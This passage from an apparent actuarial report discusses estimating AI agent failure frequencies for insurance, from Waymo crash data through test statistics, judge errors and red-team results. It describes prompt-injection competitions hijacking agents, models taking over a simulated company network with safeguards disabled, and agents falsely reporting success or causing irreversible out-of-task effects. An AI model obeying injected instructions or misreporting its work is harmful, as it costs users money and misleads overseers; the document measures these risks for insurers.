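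Waymo's totals for June 2026 allow a rough recalculation, assuming that it drove at a steady pace during the first half of that year.

| City | Crashes | Jang's miles (millions) | Crashes per million | Recalculated miles (millions) | Crashes per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 37.9 | 3.5 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 42.9 | 5.9 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 40.9 | 4.5 |
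| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 14.4 | 5.1 |

The recalculated mileage starts at the end of June 2025, so it leaves out some of that month's miles and the new rates are probably a little high. The worst city is still only 1.7 times as risky as the best after the recalculation, compared with 3.5 times in Jang's figures, and Austin is no longer the worst. An insurer using Jang's mileage would have overcharged a fleet in Austin because of an error in the denominator.

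### Setting a rate for a new city

Jang's full model starts with a baseline crash rate and multiplies it by factors for road and weather conditions, the city, the software version, and any interaction between city and version. For a city that has no driverless taxis, and so no record of its own, the model estimates the city factor from existing cities, giving more weight to those that resemble it.

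To measure how similar cities are, Jang trained a small neural network to place map cells with similar human crash frequencies close together. The data covered 5,239 cells, each about 460 metres wide, in seven cities. The inputs included street layout, population, land use and past crashes by human drivers. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 for similarity to San Francisco. Denver is most similar to Austin, at 0.76.

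| New city | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95 percent interval | Prediction with the main version's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 6.0 |

The intervals are too wide to support a price without a very large loading. The top of Miami's interval is about 250 times the bottom. The median predictions also look wrong, because all three are far below the lowest rate in any existing city, which was 2.90 in Phoenix. Boston most resembles San Francisco, but its predicted rate is about a sixth of San Francisco's rate.

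The likely cause is that Jang's formula for new cities includes the baseline, the road conditions and the city, but leaves out the software version. About 99 percent of the crashes involved the same version, and its estimated effect is 1.81 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the crash rate by about 6.1 (e^1.81). The baseline alone is about 1.02 crashes per million miles. Including the version factor raises the three predictions to between 4.2 and 7.2, within the range of the existing cities.

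This doesn't prove that the main version is six times as dangerous as the others, because the public data don't show how far each version drove. The federal file has no mileage, and Waymo publishes its miles by location, not by version. If the main version also drove 99 percent of the miles, its true crash rate could be about the same as the others'. The correction is still needed, because the baseline and the version factor match the observed crashes only when multiplied together.

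Leaving out the version factor also distorts the intervals. The data constrain the product of the baseline and the version factor much more tightly than either one separately. A prediction that uses only the baseline carries all of the baseline's uncertainty, so its interval may be too wide. If the new city were going to use an untested version, however, the model should allow for an unknown version factor. With the variation between versions that Jang estimates, that factor alone could multiply or divide the rate by about 7.

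Omitting the version factor would make a filed rate much too low. Jang uses Boston's 1.18 to illustrate what an insurer might file. Suppose an insurer expects one liability claim for every 13 reported crashes, which is roughly the ratio between Jang's crash rate and the 2024 claim rate. If the average claim costs $20,000 and the fleet drives 10 million miles, the pure premium is about $18,000 without the version factor and about $111,000 with it. An insurer that left the factor out would collect about a sixth of what it needed to pay claims.

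Early experience would correct the price only slowly. Jang treats three crashes in the first million miles as a bad result, but that result raises Boston's predicted rate to only 2.19 crashes per million miles. This is still below the average of almost three in Phoenix, the city with the lowest rate.

Jang also tested whether the similarity measure improved predictions, by hiding each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. The scores are log-likelihoods, so values closer to zero are better. Using one rate for every city scored −133, while letting rates differ between cities scored −28. Adding the similarity measure gave −30, so it didn't help. Phoenix accounts for almost two-thirds of the single rate's poor score, and its unusually low crash rate is partly a result of the mileage estimate, so the case for separate city rates is probably weaker than these scores suggest.

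Four cities may be too few to tell. Jang simulated a world in which similarity determined the differences between cities. Even there, an insurer would need about twelve cities for an 80 percent chance that the test would favour the learned measure over a simpler one. More miles in the same four cities would help little. An insurer of AI agents could have the same problem with millions of tasks from only a handful of businesses.

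### Cover priced by the automated mile

At least one insurer already charges a different price for automated miles. In January 2026, Lemonade launched cover for cars that use Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Lemonade uses data from the car to separate automated from human driving, and charges about 50 percent less per mile when the system is on. The cover was first offered in Arizona and Oregon and has since expanded to Colorado. If human driving were priced at 4 cents per mile, a customer who drove 12,000 miles a year, half of them with the system on, would pay $360 instead of $480.

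Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system despite its name, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says a person using such partial automation has to stay alert and be ready to take over. Lemonade is therefore pricing a combination of software and human supervision, so insurance claims from Waymo's driverless cars can't show whether Lemonade's discount is right.

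The discount is based on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's own safety data, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. Drivers choose when to turn the system on, and if they mostly use it on easy roads, those miles would have fewer crashes anyway. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from their figures for human drivers because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study. A comparison of Tesla's automated and manual miles needs a similar adjustment for road type.

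Tesla's own insurance business offers a much smaller discount, up to 10 percent on eligible coverages, according to Electrek. The two discounts work differently, because Tesla's depends on the share of miles a customer drives with the system each month. But Tesla has at least as much access to the data, so the gap shows that the price is still unsettled. Lemonade also expects to cut its rates further as Tesla updates the software, which would mean lowering prices before the new versions have much claims experience.

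Waymo is also arranging insurance for its planned service in Germany. Its partnership with Allianz Partners covers motor fleet insurance, general and product liability, and new kinds of insurance for automated transport (Browning, 2026, *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*).

### What AI agents lack

Insurers could start pricing automated driving because they had a long record of human driving, measured in miles. AI agents have no agreed exposure unit. One business may count a customer's request as a single conversation, while another counts it as five tasks or forty calls to a model. A human baseline is also harder to find, because few businesses fully record how often their staff make the same mistakes and what they cost.

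No US rule comparable to the crash-reporting order requires businesses to report every agent failure that causes a loss. Many failures could also go unnoticed, unlike most car crashes. Businesses could solve part of the problem by publishing how much work their agents do, as Waymo does with its miles. Insurers would still need some claims to learn how many recorded failures turn into losses. About one in 17 of Waymo's federal crash reports did, and insurers could not have learned that from the reports or the record of human drivers.

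## Failure rates from benchmarks and performance tests

The owner of an AI agent has no record like Waymo's, but it can estimate a failure rate by giving the agent test tasks and counting the failures. How much an insurer learns about failure frequency depends on the number of tasks, how independent they are and how accurately they are graded. The calculations below assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of the agent's real work. That assumption is generous for a public benchmark, whose questions may have appeared in the model's training data, but more reasonable for a performance evaluation built from a business's own tasks.

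### What a clean test run shows

Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, a rate is too high to be plausible if it would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest plausible rate therefore satisfies:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
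- p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is about 0.3 percent, so the system could still fail up to 300 times in 100,000 tasks. Bringing the bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. RAND used the same calculation to estimate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

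The retailer's agent from the credibility example handles a million tasks a year, with an average claim of $2,000. If every failure became a claim, 1,000 tests without a failure would be consistent with any pure premium from zero to $6 million. With 30,000 such tests, the top of the range falls to $200,000. One failure among those 30,000 would raise it to about $320,000.

Most published test sets are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does the calculation for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests would have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520.

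An insurer may also want to know whether an applicant deserves a discount for being safer than average. This takes more tests, because a clean run has to be much likelier for a safe agent than for an ordinary one. If the ordinary failure rate is p and the safer agent's is half that, n clean tests change the odds between the two by a factor of

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Kaur calculates the tests needed for both purposes.

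| Failure rate in question | Clean tests to rule it out at 95 percent | Clean tests to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Comparing two agents directly is even harder. If one fails 1 percent of the time and the other half as often, testers need about 3,700 tests of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The number of tests needed therefore depends on the failure rate the insurer cares about. A few hundred tests are enough to reject a customer-service agent that fails once in 50 conversations, but they provide almost no information about an agent that moves large sums and fails once in 20,000 tasks.

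Testers who find some kinds of failure may have missed others. A common way to estimate the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tasks. If 10,000 tasks produce 12 kinds of failure and 5 of them appear only once, the estimated chance is 5 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* compares its own upper bound on this chance with one based on the number of kinds seen once. The test draws 3,000 sessions at a time from a collection of 4,961, so the researchers can calculate the true chance and check both bounds against it. An insurer could use such a bound to decide how much to add for failures that nobody has seen yet.

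### Repeated runs of the same task

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail at the same task later, because a language model's output is partly random. Testers therefore often run each task several times. These repeated runs are useful, but they don't replace new tasks, because an agent that handles one refund request correctly will probably handle the same request correctly again.

The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

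Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 100 scenarios run ten times each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs give as much information as about 182 independent tests. Running each scenario a thousand times would raise that only to about 200, while running 1,000 different scenarios once each would give 1,000 independent tests.

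Kaur advises against putting 182 into the rule of three, which would give an upper bound of about 1.6 percent after a clean run, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and 182 is not a real count of tests. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. Here it gives an upper bound of about 1.0 percent, still more than three times the 0.3 percent that 1,000 independent tests would give. A run with no failures does not show whether failures cluster, so the insurer has to assume a value for the correlation. In the worst case, every repeat of a scenario gives the same result as the first run, and the upper bound after 1,000 clean runs is 3 percent.

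Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error in an agent's average score. With M tasks run N times each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + q ÷ N) ÷ M

where τ² is the variance in true success rates between tasks and q is the average chance variance of a single run. More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the true figure.

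More runs help measure how the agent performs on those 20 tasks. But an insurer covers failures on the tasks that customers will bring next year, so it should ask for more scenarios before more repeats.

Published results often leave out what an insurer would need to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results that AI developers reported. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's counted challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and the number of attempts in Google's Gemini report varied from 5 to 30. An insurer can't use any of these counts directly in the rule of three. If a developer reports 0 percent without a denominator, there may still have been failures, since the developer could have rounded the figure down.

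In an older example from Kaur, Anthropic's Claude 2 gave an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between about 0.3 and 3.1 percent. Testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the document doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. The rate per answer would be closer to a claim frequency than the rate per prompt, because users receive individual answers.

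### Mistakes by the grader

When a test has tens of thousands of runs, another language model, called a judge, usually labels each run as a success or a failure. Even a very accurate judge can badly distort a small failure rate, because nearly all the runs it labels are successes.

If θ is the true failure rate, r is the share of real failures that the judge catches and f is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, then

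Measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, and a judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good runs, then in 100,000 runs the judge flags 10 real failures and about 100 good runs. The measured failure rate is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate. An insurer using the measured rate would calculate a pure premium of $2.2 million for the retailer's agent instead of $200,000.

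Rearranging the formula gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

With a measured rate of 0.11 percent, f of 0.1 percent and r of 1, this gives the true rate of 0.01 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles the same problem when it estimates how often users see forbidden content. Pinterest starts to apply the correction when wrong flags make up about a tenth of the measured rate, and in the retailer's example they make up nine-tenths.

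The correction works only if the insurer knows f very precisely. Suppose people check 10,000 good runs and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10 of them. The estimate of f is 0.1 percent, but the 95 percent range is about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 6 in 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of its examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to make the interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An insurer measuring a failure rate near 1 in 10,000 would need an interval about a thousand times narrower.

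For rare failures, having people review every run that the judge flags takes much less work. In the example, this means reading 110 of the 100,000 runs. The review removes all the false flags but doesn't find failures that the judge missed.

A judge can miss many failures. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring agents that handled real transactions caught only about 20 percent of the problem patterns. With a judge like that, a measured failure rate near zero is almost meaningless. If the judge caught one failure in five and never raised a false alarm, 30,000 runs without a flag would bound the true failure rate at 5 in 10,000, and lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 150,000 runs without a flag. This estimate is rough because the 20 percent figure counts patterns of failure, not individual mistakes. The correction formula also helps little with a poor judge. *Bias and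 Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when a judge can barely tell good runs from bad ones, the divisor r − f becomes small, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

Testers can avoid much of this by checking the outcome with ordinary software. If the task was to refund one item in an order, a program can query the database to check whether the agent refunded that item and changed nothing else.

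### How consistently an agent succeeds

Researchers use three related measures to summarise repeated runs. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p:

- Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt, p.
- Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, pᵏ.

Pass@k can make an unreliable agent look good, since it counts a task as solved even if the agent fails k − 1 of its k attempts. This may be acceptable for code that somebody will test before using, but not for payments, where a failed first attempt can send a customer's money to the wrong account. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass^k as the measure of reliability and pass@1 as a measure of capability.

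*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating a car insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and software checked the resulting databases. The study classified some failures as wrong updates, in which the agent changed the records but left them in an incorrect state, sometimes while reporting success. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of failures that were wrong updates gives wrong updates as a share of all runs.

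| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts | Wrong updates, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar success rates on one attempt, so an insurer that looked only at those rates would charge about the same for both. But Kimi-K3 made wrong updates more than four times as often, and wrong updates probably lead to claims more often than unfinished tasks do. Other failures can be costly too. On average, about 80 percent of all failures involved tool problems, and in some of these the agent continued as if a failed action had worked.

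GPT-6 Astra's failures are also more concentrated in particular tasks than Kimi-K3's. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 47 percent of the tasks and only about a fifth of the time on the rest, while Kimi-K3 succeeded about half the time on the tasks where it was not perfect. This pattern doesn't directly change the pure premium, which depends on the average failure rate, but it does affect how the insurer can manage the risk. A business using GPT-6 Astra could find the tasks that usually go wrong and give them to staff, or the policy could exclude them. Kimi-K3 would fail some of the time on most kinds of task, and a short trial before launch could easily miss many of the failures. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent on that task.

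Averages across industries can be just as misleading. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69 percent of retail tasks and 8 percent of car insurance tasks. An insurer that had only the model's overall score of 32 percent would overestimate its failure rate in retail and underestimate it in car insurance.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring separately whether an agent gets the same outcome on each run, takes similar steps to reach it, and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time may be harder to audit and may fail in more varied ways. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends separate figures for rule-breaking, blocked actions, recovery from errors, and the frequency and severity of mistakes, with minimum standards set before testing begins. Separate figures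 are useful to insurers because they could not work out frequency and severity from a combined score.

A pass rate can also hide failures because the test environment is too tidy. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in a simulated set of phone apps and added up to four everyday hazards:

- a message from somebody other than the user, asking for a change to the task
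- an instruction planted in a record that the agent had to read
- a request to make changes in an app that the task didn't involve
- an error message that didn't say whether an action had gone through

The average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5 percent with no hazards to 31.3 percent with all the hazards present. The share of runs in which the agent claimed to have done something it had not, or reported success on an unfinished task, rose from 27 to 61 percent. The share of runs with irreversible effects outside the task rose from 1.5 to 20 percent.

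Some runs that passed still contained a failure. The original test checked only whether the databases ended in the correct state, while Lia and Dipta also read the log of the agent's actions. After an unclear error, an agent might repeat a payment without checking whether the first one had gone through. If the app happened to reject the duplicate, the run could pass, but the same behavior would cause a double payment in an app without that protection. Among the runs where agents mishandled an unclear error, 41 percent produced a duplicate effect, and in 51 percent the app rejected the repeat. An insurer that saw only the pass rate would wrongly credit the agent when the app had prevented the duplicate.

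The hazards also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 7.6 percent of tasks without hazards and 72.5 percent with all of them. GPT-6 Astra failed 9.2 percent and 27.5 percent. At these rates, GPT-6 Astra would fail less often overall if more than about 3 percent of real tasks contained all the hazards and the rest contained none. Nobody knows the real proportion, and the researchers built the hazards themselves, so neither rate can be used as the frequency of failure in real use. An insurer could still ask for both rates and use the business's own logs to estimate how often similar hazards occur.

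### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

When failures are as rare as 1 in 10,000, testers spend nearly all their effort on runs in which nothing goes wrong. Engineers in other fields have long used importance sampling to address this. They deliberately test situations in which failure is more likely, then give each failure less weight to correct for testing those situations more often than they occur.

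Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied the idea to simulated robots and cars at DeepMind. One robot fell over only about once in 110,000 attempts. They trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using data from earlier versions of the robot that fell more often. Using these predictions to choose starting positions, they found a failure after about 33 attempts. The method depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one, so it won't help testers find a completely new kind of failure introduced by an update.

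Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling on a language model's answers. They first asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each question, 1.6 percent of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each question, 74 percent of the questions got at least one harmful answer. The share of answers that were harmful could be much lower, because a question with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one in 10,000 attempts.

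To avoid generating 10,000 answers to every question, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to its activity while it writes. They then sample answers from this altered model and weight each harmful answer by

Probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe model

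Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each one. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing of the original model would probably have found no harmful answers in 500 attempts. Angell and colleagues report that their method can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, and that it matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

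The unsafe version must be able to give every harmful answer that the original might give, and must give the important ones often enough for them to appear in the sample. If the two tend to misbehave in different ways, the estimate will usually be too low. The judge must also recognise harmful answers. Testers need the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to alter its internal activity and calculate the probabilities. An insurer could do this for a business that runs an open model, but would need the developer's help for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

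The result also applies only to the exact wording of one question. When the researchers had another model reword the questions, the chance of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. To get a failure rate for a real service, an insurer would have to average over the questions customers ask and all the ways they phrase them.

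Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, address that variation between questions in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate an "elicitation probability" for each test question, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular bad behavior. Most questions have a tiny probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. A larger set of questions will usually contain some that are worse than any in a smaller set. The researchers forecast how much worse using extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics developed for events such as record floods.

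For many kinds of data, the most extreme values follow a predictable curve. Here, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls as a power of the number of questions. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in questions. If it keeps halving, the worst question in 10,000 would have a probability of 10⁻², or 1 percent, and the worst in 100,000 would have a probability of 10 percent. In practice, the forecast comes from taking logarithms twice, fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, and extending it.

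The main tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100 to 1,000 test questions used to forecast the risk from 10,000 to 500,000. When forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, the estimate of the highest probability that any single question would produce a specific harmful output was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. An insurer would care more about the total risk over all questions. With 1,000 test questions, forecasts of the chance that a specific harmful output would appear at least once were typically off by a factor of about 20. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions was off by a factor of about 300.

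A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 is far too inaccurate for setting a premium. It could still help an insurer decide whether to offer cover at all, by indicating whether a rare failure is likely to happen once a year or once a century across all its policyholders. The forecast assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. This may be reasonable for ordinary customers, but attackers change their questions when the old ones stop working. The ten highest values can also vary a good deal between test sets.

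This method requires less access to the model than importance sampling does. Testers can use the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words, if the developer provides them. Otherwise they can ask each question many times and count the bad answers. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, or at least a million answers in total. They suggested importance sampling to reduce that number. Angell and colleagues later combined the two ideas, and used rates for 30 percent of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent.

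Both methods have so far been tested on short exchanges. An agent processing a refund may take a dozen steps, and its success may depend on a database or on what a customer says next. Importance sampling would require multiplying weights across all those steps, so small errors could grow quickly.

An insurer without access to the model can apply a simpler form of importance sampling to the tasks themselves. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest by checking suspicious content more often and then reweighting the results so that the estimate still represents what users see. Suppose large refunds are 2 percent of the retailer's real tasks and seem the most likely to go wrong. Testers run 5,000 large refunds and 5,000 other tasks, and find 20 failures, all among the refunds. Large refunds fail 0.4 percent of the time, so they contribute 0.02 × 0.4 percent, or 0.8 failures per 10,000 tasks overall.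 A random sample of 10,000 tasks would have included only about 200 large refunds and probably found one failure or none.

The other tasks, which make up 98 percent of the work, are now the main source of uncertainty. By the rule of three, 5,000 tests of these tasks without a failure leave an upper bound of 6 failures per 10,000. Concentrating tests on large refunds gives the insurer a good estimate of their failure rate, but only more tests of ordinary tasks can show that those are as safe as assumed.

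## What red-team results say about frequency and severity

Red teamers concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong, as the retailer did with large refunds. The retailer could correct for this by reweighting its results because it knew how common large refunds were. An insurer can't reweight red-team results the same way because nobody knows what share of real inputs will come from attackers.

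### What an attack success rate counts

Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents through text in the emails, files and web pages the agents read. The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

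Overall, 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded. But participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and the same 8,648 successes make up 12.8 percent of submissions. An underwriter comparing two products would need to know whether each developer had calculated its rate from attempts or from submissions.

The rules made attacks easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants could read the conversation they were interfering with and knew which action they had to trigger, while real attackers would have to find this out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn "rather than real-world attack frequencies". But a real attacker could also see how the agent reacted and continue from there, which participants could not do. In most scenarios, participants also had to stop the agent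 from revealing the attack to its user. In those scenarios, an attempt would not count as a success if the agent sent money to a thief and then told the user, even though the money would be lost.

The success rate also depends on who is attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 percent. If every attempt had an independent 3.4 percent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 30 percent of the time. With a selected set of attacks, the success rate within ten attempts was close to 100 percent for most models. The 3.4 percent rate describes a crowd of mixed ability, so the rate for selected attacks is more relevant to an insurer worried about professional criminals.

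*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only for a stated threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, resources and information and what counts as success. Some researchers count an attack as successful if at least one of 392 responses is harmful. An attack that works 1 percent of the time would then count as successful about 98 percent of the time. Grading errors can also create false differences between products. In one example, two systems both fail against half of all attacks, but a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each gives them success rates of 46 and 60 percent.

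### The conditions behind a perfect score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked three OpenAI models to take control of the research systems on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

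The AI is the attacker here, so the result matters most to insurers of companies that such a model might attack. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its chance of success above about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only under the conditions of the test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of those conditions. The right-hand column is a rough judgement of how each would affect the success rate.

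| Condition in the test | Likely effect, compared with an attack on a real company |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Raises success, compared with the public versions |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to intrusions | Raises success |
| One Windows security feature was off | Raises success |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Raises success, if the real company is up to date |
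| A router error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | Raises success |
| The network had no cloud services | Unclear |
| The network was small, with no real users or outdated systems | Probably lowers success |
| No person helped the models | Lowers success |

An underwriter can't turn this list into a single correction factor. Testers would have to repeat the runs with staff watching for intruders, and change nothing else, to learn how much the success rate would fall at a company that has such staff.

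OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Multiplying the perfect score by the remaining 8.5 percent would not give the probability that an attack succeeds. A long attack may need the model to answer many requests, which would make success much less likely, but an attacker can also repeat a refused request or switch to another model, which would make it more likely.

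### How the attempt rate changes the premium

Specialists in cyber risk already separate how often attacks happen from how often they work. FAIR Institute's *FAIR Terminology 101*, a guide to a widely used method for estimating cyber losses, multiplies the frequency of "threat events" by the target's vulnerability. FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* defines vulnerability as the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event, or equivalently that the attacker's capability exceeds the target's resistance. For an AI agent the formula becomes:

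Frequency of attack claims = attempts per exposure unit × success per attempt

A red team can supply only the second term. Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million tasks a year and every successful attack on it leads to a $2,000 claim. The table uses the lowest and highest success rates from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

| Attempts per million tasks | Pure premium at 0.5 percent success | Pure premium at 8.5 percent success |
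|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $1,700 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $17,000,000 |

Choosing the more resistant model cuts the premium by a factor of 17, but the attempt rate changes it by a factor of 10,000. A retailer with the resistant model and 100,000 attempts should pay about six times as much as one with the weak model and 1,000 attempts.

The formula also assumes that attackers don't learn. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average to find one that works. If the attacker can then repeat it 50 times before the retailer notices, there are 51 losses from 250 attempts, a success rate of about 20 percent, or forty times the tested rate. An insurer should therefore ask how quickly the business would detect a successful attack as well as how often attacks succeed.

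Tasks may also be a poor exposure unit for attacks. A retailer that doubles its sales won't necessarily attract twice as many attackers, but it might attract more if it lets its agent issue larger refunds. A better basis for the price could be the number of attempted attacks per month on agents with similar access to money and data.

### Where an attempt rate could come from

The most direct source on how often attacks occur is the business's own logs. Trout and colleagues list data that model providers could share with insurers, including how often their safeguards block a customer's requests and which tools the agent uses. Safeguards block some innocent requests and miss some attacks, but an insurer can correct for both errors when estimating the number of attacks from blocked requests.

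Suppose the retailer's filter blocks 900 requests in a year, and staff judge that 300 of them were real attacks. If red teamers have found that the filter catches 90 percent of attacks, there were an estimated 333 attempts (300 ÷ 0.9), of which about 33 got past the filter. The insurer can then estimate the number of successful attacks by multiplying the red team's success rate by the number of attempts it applies to. If testers attacked the whole system with the filter on, the rate applies to all 333 attempts. If they attacked the agent without the filter, it applies only to the 33. Using the wrong number would make the estimated frequency wrong by a factor of ten.

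Red teamers' attacks may be harder to catch than most real ones. If the filter catches 99 percent of real attacks, the estimated number of attempts falls only slightly, to 303, but the number that get past the filter falls from 33 to 3.

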